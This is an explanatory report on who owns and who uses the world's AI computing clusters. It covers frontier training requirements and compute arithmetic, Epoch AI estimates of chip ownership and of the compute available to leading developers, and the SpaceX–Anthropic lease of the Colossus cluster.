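# Public and private AI computing clusters: who owns them, who can use them, and who can train frontier models

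## What "public" and "private" mean here, and what frontier training requires

An AI computing cluster is a group of specialised processors, or AI chips, connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one job. Developers use clusters to train AI models and later to run them for users. Training means adjusting a model's billions or trillions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Most AI chips are graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia; Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are the main alternatives. Training a frontier model, one at or near the best current capability, usually takes tens of thousands of chips working together for months. Few organisations have that many, so a developer's prospects depend heavily on who owns the chips and on what terms others can use them.

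"Public" has two meanings when applied to computing. In the industry, a "public cloud" is a service that sells computing to any qualifying customer, and the seller is normally a private company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. In policy writing, "public compute" means computing that a government or public institution owns or pays for and makes available for purposes it chooses, such as university research. A start-up that rents chips from Amazon therefore uses the public cloud but not public compute, while a university group whose government grant pays for time on Amazon's chips uses both.

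### Owners and routes of access

Who owns the chips and how users get access to them are separate questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, keeps one set of estimates for owners and another for users, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that each has its own influence on where AI goes. A developer need not own the chips it uses. MiniMax, a Chinese developer with models on the market, used only cloud services for its research computing, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). A machine's location does not settle who uses it either, since customers can reach many AI supercomputers remotely, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

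Users get access to a cluster in four main ways. With in-house use, the owner runs its own jobs. A committed contract reserves capacity for several years and usually sets a minimum payment that the customer owes whether or not it uses the chips. On-demand customers rent by the hour without a long commitment, subject to availability and account limits. An allocation gives a user a fixed amount of time on the cluster after a successful application. All four exist on both privately and publicly owned clusters, though some combinations are rare.

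| Route | Private owner | Public owner |
|---|---|---|
| In-house use | xAI training its Grok models on Colossus, the cluster it built in Memphis | US nuclear weapons laboratories running simulations on El Capitan, a government supercomputer in California |
| Committed contract | OpenAI using capacity from Oracle in Abilene, Texas | The Swiss weather service running its forecasts on Alps, a state-owned supercomputer |
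| On-demand rental | A start-up renting GPUs by the hour from Amazon | Companies paying for time on LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland |
| Allocation | Academics spending cloud credits that companies gave to the US National AI Research Resource pilot | Swiss researchers with a grant of time on Alps |

Alps appears twice because the table lists arrangements, and one machine can host several. Arrangements can also change, as when xAI later leased Colossus to a competitor. The middle rows fit the public column only loosely. The Swiss weather service is itself a public body, and a company that wants time on LUMI goes through more paperwork than a cloud customer with a credit card. Most of the world's capacity is in the private column in any case, since companies held about 80% of the performance that Pilz and colleagues counted in 2025.

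The route largely determines how a user can lose access. An in-house user depends only on governments and the power company. A customer with a committed contract has whatever protection the contract gives, and an hourly renter has much less. A user with an allocation first needs a review panel's approval, then loses access when the hours run out.

### Why scattered chips will not do

In each step of training, the chips process different parts of a batch of data and calculate how the model's parameters, its internal numbers, should change. They then pool these results and apply the same change everywhere, so that the next step begins from an identical model. No chip can properly start that step until the pooling is finished, so a slow connection anywhere delays every chip. The largest models are also too big for a single chip's memory, so engineers split each copy across many chips, which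 must exchange intermediate results many times within each step.

A rough calculation shows how much the network matters. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each training step produces two bytes of proposed change per parameter, so the chips must pool two terabytes at every step. Suppose also that the run has 300,000 steps in 100 days, or about 29 seconds per step. Inside a cluster, a thousand chips that jointly hold one copy of the model, each with its own connection of 400 gigabits per second, can send those two terabytes in about 0.04 seconds. A single line of 10 gigabits per second between two buildings needs about 27 minutes. At that rate, the 100-day run would take more than fifteen years, and the chips would be idle for nearly all of it.

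Slower connections between chips make training less efficient even inside one building. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 chip with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower connections to other chips. Denain and Wu therefore assume that only 15–35% of an H800's peak capacity goes to useful training work, which is lower than Epoch AI's usual figure.

Engineers can reduce the problem by compressing the data that chips exchange, exchanging it less often or laying dedicated fibre between sites. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to split runs across several locations more often, mainly because of electricity. On the trends they measured, the leading machine of 2030 would draw 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Epoch AI sees another possible reason. Longer training runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so if runs stop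 getting longer, developers may add chips by spreading the work over more clusters. But such a run would still need large clusters with very good links between them. Thirty thousand chips acquired a few dozen at a time, in whichever data centres had some free, would be nearly useless for it.

The run also needs its chips for the whole period. In a cluster of tens of thousands of chips, some fail at least every few days. Engineers can plan for this by regularly saving the model's state and restarting from the last copy, but losing a third of the cluster to another customer in week nine is much harder to handle. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that the most capable systems take months to train and occupy a large fraction of a company's computing power during that time.

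### The final run and everything around it

All this applies to the final training run, which produces the named model. Its two main stages are pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage where the model learns, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful assistant. Pretraining needs the tight network most. Reinforcement learning consists largely of the model producing attempts to be scored, and separate groups of chips can do much of that in parallel.

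Before the final training run, developers run trials at smaller scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. This work costs far more than the final run itself. Denain and Wu compared spending on final runs with total spending on research computing at three developers. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. They accounted for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that each spent less than a twentieth as much and had to disclose their costs when they went public. The MiniMax figure depends on an uncertain estimate for its video models, without which it falls to around 12%. The gap is probably smaller when measured in calculations instead of money, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

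The final training run can shrink while the total computing used to develop a model grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than it used for GPT-4.5, but that GPT-5 probably took more when experiments are included.

After training, a company serves the model, which means running it for users. Each request needs only a small group of chips, so the company can serve from buildings in many countries, and chips closer to users answer faster. Serving is a large expense but isn't necessarily the largest. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to its stock market filing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of that money went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

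So a frontier developer needs the big cluster for the final run, but that cluster alone is not enough. If the ratios at OpenAI and Z.ai are typical, a company that can pay for only one frontier run has roughly a tenth of the research budget it needs. The rest of the work can run on smaller, more scattered machines.

### Measuring a run

The unit for the size of a run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. (FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, is a speed.) The total for a run follows from four quantities:

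**total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds**

Peak speed is the maximum speed the manufacturer advertises for one chip. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that goes into useful training work. Chips lose most of the rest waiting for the network or for memory. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, has a peak of about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training.

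The reference run is a training run of 10^26 FLOP, completed in 100 days on H100s at 40% utilisation. Each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 per hour, so the run takes about 69 million chip-hours. Completing it in 100 days, or 2,400 hours, requires about 29,000 chips. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the chip time alone costs roughly $100 million to $210 million.

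Belfield writes that by 2024, 10^26 was the size of the largest training run yet and had become a standard threshold for extra regulatory scrutiny. Two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use the same number.

Doubling the number of chips halves the training time if utilisation stays the same, so 58,000 H100s would finish the reference run in 50 days. But utilisation often falls. At 15%, the bottom of Denain and Wu's range, the run needs 185 million chip-hours, or 77,000 chips for the same 100 days.

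Because chips differ so much, capacity is commonly expressed in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed. Raw chip counts can be very misleading. In 2019 the leading AI machine was Summit, a US government supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It had 27,648 chips, nearly as many as the reference run used, but they were an older type. Pilz and colleagues found that Colossus, with 200,000 H100-class chips in March 2025, had more than 50 times Summit's performance, which makes Summit equivalent to fewer than 4,000 H100s. At the same utilisation, Summit would have needed about two years for the reference run. H100e measures only combined peak speed and leaves out the network, so 29,000 H100e in one hall count the same as 29,000 spread across forty towns.

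The biggest sites can now easily complete the reference run. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, more than 20 times a month. Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so 20 such runs equal four reference runs. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 GPT-4 runs a month by the end of 2027, or about 45 reference runs.

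### How large the runs of 2026 were

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute of any model. In early December, Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's figures, put it at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 9.4 reference runs, or about 270,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, an earlier record holder, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or five reference runs.

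The formula makes the GPT-6 Astra number look reasonable. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. These were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each equal to about 2.5 H100e. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would reach 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 109 days, a plausible length for a frontier run. This only weakly confirms the number, because Epoch AI may have used the same chip count to estimate it.

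These estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI grades them by confidence, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives the margins as a factor of 3 either way for the best grade, 10 for the middle one and 31 for the most speculative. Even at the best grade, GPT-6 Astra could equal anywhere from 3 to 28 reference runs. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading models, so a larger run may well exist.

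In early December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, added that the count includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used "considerably less". A reply there pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. That seems the natural reading, but several models at or near the frontier still took less compute than one reference run, while GPT-6 Astra took perhaps nine.

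Better training methods account for much of this. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. He also calls computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning still consume so much of it. If he is right, more organisations will be able to afford a frontier-sized final run, though far fewer of them will have the money for the research needed to plan it.

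## Who owns the world's AI chips and who uses them

In 2019 governments and universities owned most of the computing power in the world's large AI supercomputers, but companies have since overtaken them. Pilz and colleagues traced this shift by compiling details of about 500 AI supercomputers from company announcements, news reports and supercomputer rankings. They included a machine if it was on a single campus and, when it opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. By March 2025 that threshold was about 2,000 H100e, too high to include a new university cluster of a few hundred chips.

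### Public, private and mixed owners

The machines are classified by owner as private, public or mixed. Private machines belong to companies, and public ones to government bodies or universities. Mixed machines either have owners from both sectors or are private projects that got more than 25% of their funding from a government. Who uses a machine doesn't affect its class, so a company's cluster would count as private even if a ministry rented all of it.

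The private share of total performance rose from just under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. Public capacity still grew fast, at 1.8 times a year according to Epoch AI, but private capacity grew at 2.7 times a year. At those rates, public capacity multiplies about 34-fold in six years and private capacity nearly 390-fold.

The largest individual machines diverged similarly, with leading company systems growing by a factor of 2.7 a year and leading public ones by a factor of 1.9. By March 2025, El Capitan, the largest known public machine, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. El Capitan had cost about $600 million, while the hardware in Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion. Governments also tend to build only a few machines, for research, while a large technology company may build dozens to train models and serve millions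 of users.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and coverage varies widely by owner. It includes about 43% of Meta's chips and perhaps 20% of Microsoft's, but under 4% of Google's TPUs and none of Apple's chips. It probably covers a much larger share of government machines, because governments usually announce them.

The true private share is therefore probably well above 80%. Suppose the data cover half of all public capacity but only an eighth of the rest. Correcting for that would cut the public share from 15% to about 4%. The exact percentages are thus unreliable, especially since one newly discovered machine could change them noticeably. But the shift towards companies is so large that gaps in the data are very unlikely to explain it, and if anything they make it look smaller than it is.

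Public bodies can rent private machines, as Pilz and colleagues point out, so a low public share of ownership does not by itself shut a university out, though price often does. Pilz and colleagues also note that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can be too expensive for academic researchers. The reference run needs 29,000 chips for more than three months.

### Counting chips instead of machines

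Epoch AI has since used a different method, which does not require finding each cluster. It starts from the number of chips that manufacturers sold and works out who bought them.

The main evidence of who owns chips from Nvidia, the largest seller, is the company's regular statement to investors that a handful of very large customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates to divide that half among them, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For example, analysts' figures from 2024 gave Meta about 11% of Nvidia's data centre sales. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centres. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. Ownership of Google's TPUs and Amazon's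 Trainium chips is easier to estimate because the two companies kept nearly all of them until 2026.

Most AI chips belong to hyperscalers, the largest data centre companies. As of September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An earlier version of the 2025 estimate was about two-thirds, so revisions can change it by several points.

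Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. All Chinese companies combined had just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites one estimate that more than 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Adding those would raise the Chinese total by perhaps a tenth.

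These estimates don't list governments separately. The remaining 24% includes public machines outside China, xAI, neoclouds (newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips), and the many companies that bought smaller numbers of chips. The public machines are probably a small part of it. El Capitan is equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, or 0.2% of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

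Epoch AI treats a company as the owner of the chips it appears to control, even where outside investors hold part of the legal title, as they do at some of xAI's data centres. It measures H100e by peak speed in an 8-bit number format, whereas the reference run uses 16-bit. Epoch AI considers the measure most accurate for training. For serving users, memory speed matters more, so a chip with a modest H100e rating can do very well.

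### The five largest users

The list of the biggest users looks quite different from the list of owners. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the computing capacity available to the five developers it believes have the most. Two of them are divisions of larger companies: Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, and Meta Superintelligence Labs. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which the rocket company SpaceX bought in 2026. The estimates cover chips available for research, training and serving users, including idle ones.

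| Developer | H100e in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

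OpenAI probably used the most chips of any developer but owned very few of them. The 1.74 million H100e it used would be enough for 60 reference runs at once if the chips were in suitable clusters and OpenAI had no other use for them. About half of its computing in 2025 went to serving users.

The five central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Installation takes months, so Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. The five developers therefore had about 38% of running capacity if 16 million were in operation, or 51% if 12 million were. Their share was probably under half, because the 12 million figure assumes slow installation, which would also have left Google and Meta with fewer working chips.

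Nobody has a good breakdown of the rest. Epoch AI suggests that much of it goes to smaller language-model companies and to serving open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Some also goes to image and video generation, biology, robotics and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements.

### From gigawatts and dollars to chips

Developers rarely say exactly which chips they have, so Epoch AI infers the number from other information that they disclose or journalists uncover. The most useful information is how much electrical power they use. OpenAI reported using 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

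The number of chips that 1.9 gigawatts can run depends on their type. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows about 1,450 watts for each H100, including its share of the surrounding equipment, and about 2,090 watts for a newer Blackwell chip worth 2.5 H100e. OpenAI's power could therefore run about 1.3 million H100e if all its chips were H100s, or 2.3 million if all were Blackwells. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay for installation, and estimates 1.74 million H100e.

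This estimate could be wrong because OpenAI's figures are rounded and the installation delay is a guess. Epoch AI also estimates a roughly one in ten chance that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads, which would mean OpenAI had fewer chips. The total probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Including those chips could raise the total by up to about a quarter.

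Spending provides a separate check. The calculation is simplest for Anthropic at the end of 2024, when Epoch AI had no power figure. From press reports of Anthropic's annual cloud bills, Epoch AI estimated that the company was then spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year. At an assumed price of $1.95 per H100e-hour, one H100e cost about $17,000 for a full year (8,760 hours), so Anthropic's spending paid for about 209,000 of them.

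For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the same method gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to the estimate from power. The estimates for a year earlier are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Their ranges still overlap, but an error of a third in either direction is clearly possible, even for OpenAI, which has disclosed more than any other developer.

Anthropic's figure for 2025 is less reliable. It is based on an estimate of 1.4 gigawatts in a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in the comparison. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power as OpenAI, but press reports indicate that it spent only 42% as much on cloud computing. Both could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. Epoch AI used the memo's power estimate and widened the margin of error.

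The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest range, because nearly all of its chips were in Colossus and a second Memphis site whose size SpaceX has disclosed. Google and Meta are harder to estimate because, although their total fleets are fairly well known, neither company says how much of its fleet goes to its AI lab.

### How Google divides five million H100e

Google is the clearest example of the gap between owning chips and using them. At the end of 2025, it owned about 3.7 million H100e of its own TPUs and 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that 69% of this total, or 3.4 million H100e, was operational.

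Google's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine learning computing went to Google Cloud in 2025, and that slightly more than half would in 2026. Google Cloud uses some of its share to serve Gemini to businesses, and Epoch AI counts those chips towards Google DeepMind. It guesses that they make up about 35% of the cloud half. Of the computing Google uses internally, Epoch AI assigns about 57% to Google DeepMind, for research and for serving Gemini to consumers. The rest supports advertising, search, maps and other products.

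Multiplying these central estimates out gives a rough division of the whole fleet:

| Use of Google's chips, end of 2025 | H100e |
|---|---|
| Bought but not yet running | 1.6 million |
| Google Cloud: outside customers and other developers' models | 1.1 million |
| Google Cloud: Gemini for businesses | 0.6 million |
| Internal: DeepMind research and Gemini for consumers | 1.0 million |
| Internal: advertising, search and other products | 0.7 million |

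So Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million H100e, less than a third of what its parent owned. That was slightly fewer than OpenAI had, but the ranges overlap so much that either could have had more. Anthropic, a direct competitor to Google DeepMind, is one of the outside customers in the second row.

Google itself reported the even split between cloud and internal use, but didn't say whether it was counting chips, dollars or electricity. The other shares involve much guesswork. Epoch AI supports a large DeepMind share by noting that Google's parent company spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research, not far below the $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that 40% of Google's computing goes to DeepMind's training alone. If so, serving Gemini to consumers would use most of the remaining internal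 computing and leave very little for search and advertising, which seems implausible. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share at between a third and two-thirds of running capacity.

### Meta owns a large fleet and also rents

At the end of 2025 Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which roughly 1.7 million were running. Meta has no cloud business, but its AI lab shares these chips with the systems that recommend posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Those systems are now large AI models too, and they support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year. Early in 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to this core business.

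Later that year the company changed course and spent heavily on recruiting researchers for Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI estimates the lab's share of Meta's running chips at about half, with a range from 33% to 80%, but calls this a rough judgement. Analysts' estimates are also close to half.

Starting in late 2025, Meta also signed contracts to rent chips from Google, CoreWeave, Oracle and Nebius, another neocloud. The contracts are worth a total of $7–8 billion a year, according to press reports. Little of this capacity was available by the end of 2025. CoreWeave's accounts for early 2026 imply that Meta was then paying the company no more than a third of the full rate. Epoch AI's central estimate for all the rented capacity at the end of 2025 is about 90,000 H100e, all of which Epoch assigns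 to Meta's AI lab.

Meta rents chips, despite owning 2.3 million H100 equivalents, because its own chips were already in profitable use and buying more meant waiting for data centres and power. Google, the world's largest owner, has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX from October 2026.

### Growth in 2026 and the room left

All these estimates describe the end of 2025, and capacity has grown a great deal since. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than half the computing power of Google's TPU fleet at the end of 2025. Google may not own all of the new TPUs, because Broadcom planned to start selling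 them to other companies, including Anthropic.

Anthropic and OpenAI are growing faster than the industry as a whole. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its computing bill is growing about fourfold a year, while OpenAI's is growing threefold. Computing does not grow at exactly the same rate as spending because prices change. Chips get cheaper for a given speed over the years, but rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026 as supply ran short.

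In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the two companies together had 15–20% of the world's running capacity at the end of 2025. It also considered a scenario in which they start at 20% and quadruple their computing each year while the world total triples. Their share would then grow by a third every year, reaching about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five.

This is an illustration, not a forecast, and the later figures fit it only loosely. But it shows that the two companies can't grow faster than the industry for long. Once they have most of the world's chips, they can grow only as fast as manufacturers can make more. Epoch AI calculates that for the two companies to keep quadrupling after that, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic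 growth. The companies' growth could also slow well before their share reaches 80%, because other customers have already reserved much of the remaining capacity under long contracts.

Investors, rather than developers or hyperscalers, may own some of the new capacity. Broadcom has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. That is over ten times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. If investors own these chips, hyperscalers could own a smaller share of the total even as the same few developers use more.

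### Does ownership decide who can train?

OpenAI rented nearly all of its computing when it trained GPT-6 Astra, so even the largest known training runs don't require a developer to own the chips. Some of the largest data centres are also used by companies that don't own them. According to Epoch AI, several sites have held the record for the largest AI data centre since 2024, including Colossus, Microsoft's site in Atlanta, Meta's Prometheus and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon built the New Carlisle site for Anthropic, and SpaceX has leased Colossus to Anthropic.

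Owning many chips is not enough to produce a frontier model, either. At the end of 2025, Meta owned more chips than OpenAI rented. But its largest disclosed training run that year, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used only 32,000 H100s, and Meta never released the model. Microsoft and Amazon are among the four largest owners of AI chips, but Epoch AI judges their in-house labs to be well behind those of Google and Meta.

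The same is true of governments. On paper, El Capitan could complete the reference run in about 66 days at 40% utilisation. Its AMD chips might do worse, since SemiAnalysis found a closely related AMD chip less useful than the H100 for large-scale training. Even at half that utilisation, the run would take a little over four months. So the US government already owns a machine big enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but the run would take the whole machine away from nuclear weapons research for months.

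Owners do pay less for compute than renters. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind's TPUs cost Google less than $1 per H100e-hour, because Google pays no cloud company's profit margin and its own chips are cheaper to run. Nvidia chips rented on long contracts cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour in August 2025. At those prices, the reference run would cost DeepMind less than $69 million and a renter $90 million to $110 million. The difference would not keep out a well-funded renter, though it applies to all the experiments as well as the final run.

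Chip owners matter mainly because they decide who else can use the chips. Five companies hold 71% of the supply, and every developer without its own fleet needs at least one owner to agree to a large contract. No single owner can shut out a developer that has the money, because the five compete with each other and with neoclouds. OpenAI has used at least three suppliers and Anthropic at least four. A university or small start-up can usually rent some chips, but an owner has little reason to set aside 29,000 of them for a customer that can't commit to paying for years.

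## Colossus: a cluster built for one developer, then leased to a competitor

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, built the Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its Grok models. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and three months later it leased the entire cluster to Anthropic, a direct competitor. The lease changed who used the chips but not who owned them.

### Built in a hurry

xAI saved time by moving into an existing factory building. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for the company's stock market listing, the first group of chips in Colossus was running after 122 days. At Colossus 2, a second site nearby, the first group took 91 days. SpaceX compares this with about two years for a typical new data centre of 100 megawatts. The comparison flatters SpaceX, because the two years include construction on an empty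 site and the shorter times cover only the first chips at each location. But xAI kept up the pace. By March 2025 Pilz and colleagues counted 200,000 chips in Colossus, with about $7 billion of hardware and 300 megawatts of power. By June 2026 the two sites together had about 1.0 gigawatt.

The local grid could not supply that much power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers to generate its own. It also installed large batteries from Tesla, another of Musk's companies. The batteries even out the demand for power, which swings sharply when thousands of chips stop calculating at the same time to exchange results.

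Investors paid for most of this, because xAI's own revenue was small. The company raised $6 billion in May 2024, another $6 billion that December and $10 billion in mid-2025, half of it as debt. SpaceX's accounts, since restated to include xAI in earlier years, show $12.7 billion of capital spending on AI in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026, about three-quarters of SpaceX's total for that quarter.

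Most of the money went on chips rather than buildings. An early draft of SpaceX's IPO filing put the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry norm, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. SpaceX later removed the number. Morningstar suggests that SpaceX could recover its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month at the rent Anthropic agreed to pay. That can only be true of the buildings and their power supply, because the hardware in the first Colossus cost about $23 million per megawatt, nearly nine times the figure in the draft.

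### What ownership gave xAI, and what it cost

As the owner, xAI could put every chip on one job without asking anyone. Grok 4 took about five reference runs' worth of computing, which would occupy all 200,000 chips for 72 days at 40% utilisation. A renter would have needed a supplier willing to reserve the whole site for it for ten weeks. xAI also chose the chips and the network, and decided which experiments had to wait during a big run.

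SpaceX argues that owning its clusters lets it train models faster and more cheaply. It also says ownership "eliminates external bottlenecks", which overstates the benefit because xAI still needed chips from Nvidia and permits from local officials.

Permits for the gas turbines caused a long dispute. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, counted 35 turbines at the Memphis site in aerial photographs and objected that xAI had no air pollution permit for them. xAI and local officials said temporary turbines didn't need one in their first year. People in the mostly Black neighbourhoods nearby, where the air was already polluted, protested, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, threatened to sue. The county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. A similar dispute followed across the state line in Mississippi, where xAI installed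 turbines for Colossus 2. A company that rents its chips leaves such problems to the data centre's owner, although delays can still affect it.

An owner also pays for its chips whether or not it uses them. If the $7 billion of hardware in Colossus lasts five years, every idle day wastes nearly $4 million. xAI could not have absorbed that for long. In 2025 SpaceX's AI segment, which includes the social network X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion. That loss exceeded the $4.4 billion profit from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business.

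### The contracts with Anthropic

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced the lease of all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of power. The deal soon grew to include part of Colossus 2. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies told the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In June, SpaceX described a deal for about 325,000 GPUs across both sites at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. In October, Anthropic described several agreements, amended since May, worth up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (IT之家, 2026), which cites Reuters, gave an intermediate figure of $84.5 billion in late September.

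| Terms as filed in 2026 | Monthly fee at full delivery | Total | When either side can first give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, May | $1.25 billion | About $45 billion | No minimum period mentioned |
| SpaceX, June | $1.25 billion | About $45 billion | After three months |
| Anthropic, October | About $3.1 billion, from December | Up to $120.5 billion | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |

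The notice terms caused some confusion at first. In the May filing, which Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX wrote only that either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Musk then called the deal a 180-day lease, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, and a few days later SpaceX added the initial three months to its filing. Musk's description matches the amended filing, since three months plus 90 days is about 180 days.

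The $120.5 billion is therefore a maximum. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, points out that Anthropic won't have to spend it all if the agreements end early. By Cape Fear Advisors' dates, the first agreement could end in early April 2027 and the second at the end of May. Even if both lasted until the end of May at the full rate, Anthropic would pay less than $19 billion from December onwards, under a sixth of the total.

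SpaceX did not file the contracts themselves. When the SEC's staff asked why not, SpaceX replied that its business did not substantially depend on them, partly because either side could end them on 90 days' notice. SpaceX has not named Anthropic in a filing since its final prospectus of 12 June. Its third-quarter report lists a "Customer B" that supplied 34.5% of revenue, or about $5.03 billion, and Bloomberg reported in October that this customer is Anthropic.

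The figures from the two companies fit that report. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the same quarter, without naming the seller. Customer B's payments averaged $1.68 billion a month, which is between the June and October rates, as expected if SpaceX was still delivering chips. The identification is very likely right, although neither company has confirmed it in a filing.

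Anthropic seems to pay a high price for a contract it can leave so soon. The June terms come to about $5.30 per GPU-hour, but many of the GPUs are faster than an H100. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100e. If the roughly 105,000 GPUs outside Colossus 1 are Blackwell chips, each worth 2.5 H100e, the price falls to about $3 per H100e-hour. Long contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025, and the 30% rise in rents in early 2026 would bring that to about $2.10 at most. Anthropic states in its amended filing that its short-term compute costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts.

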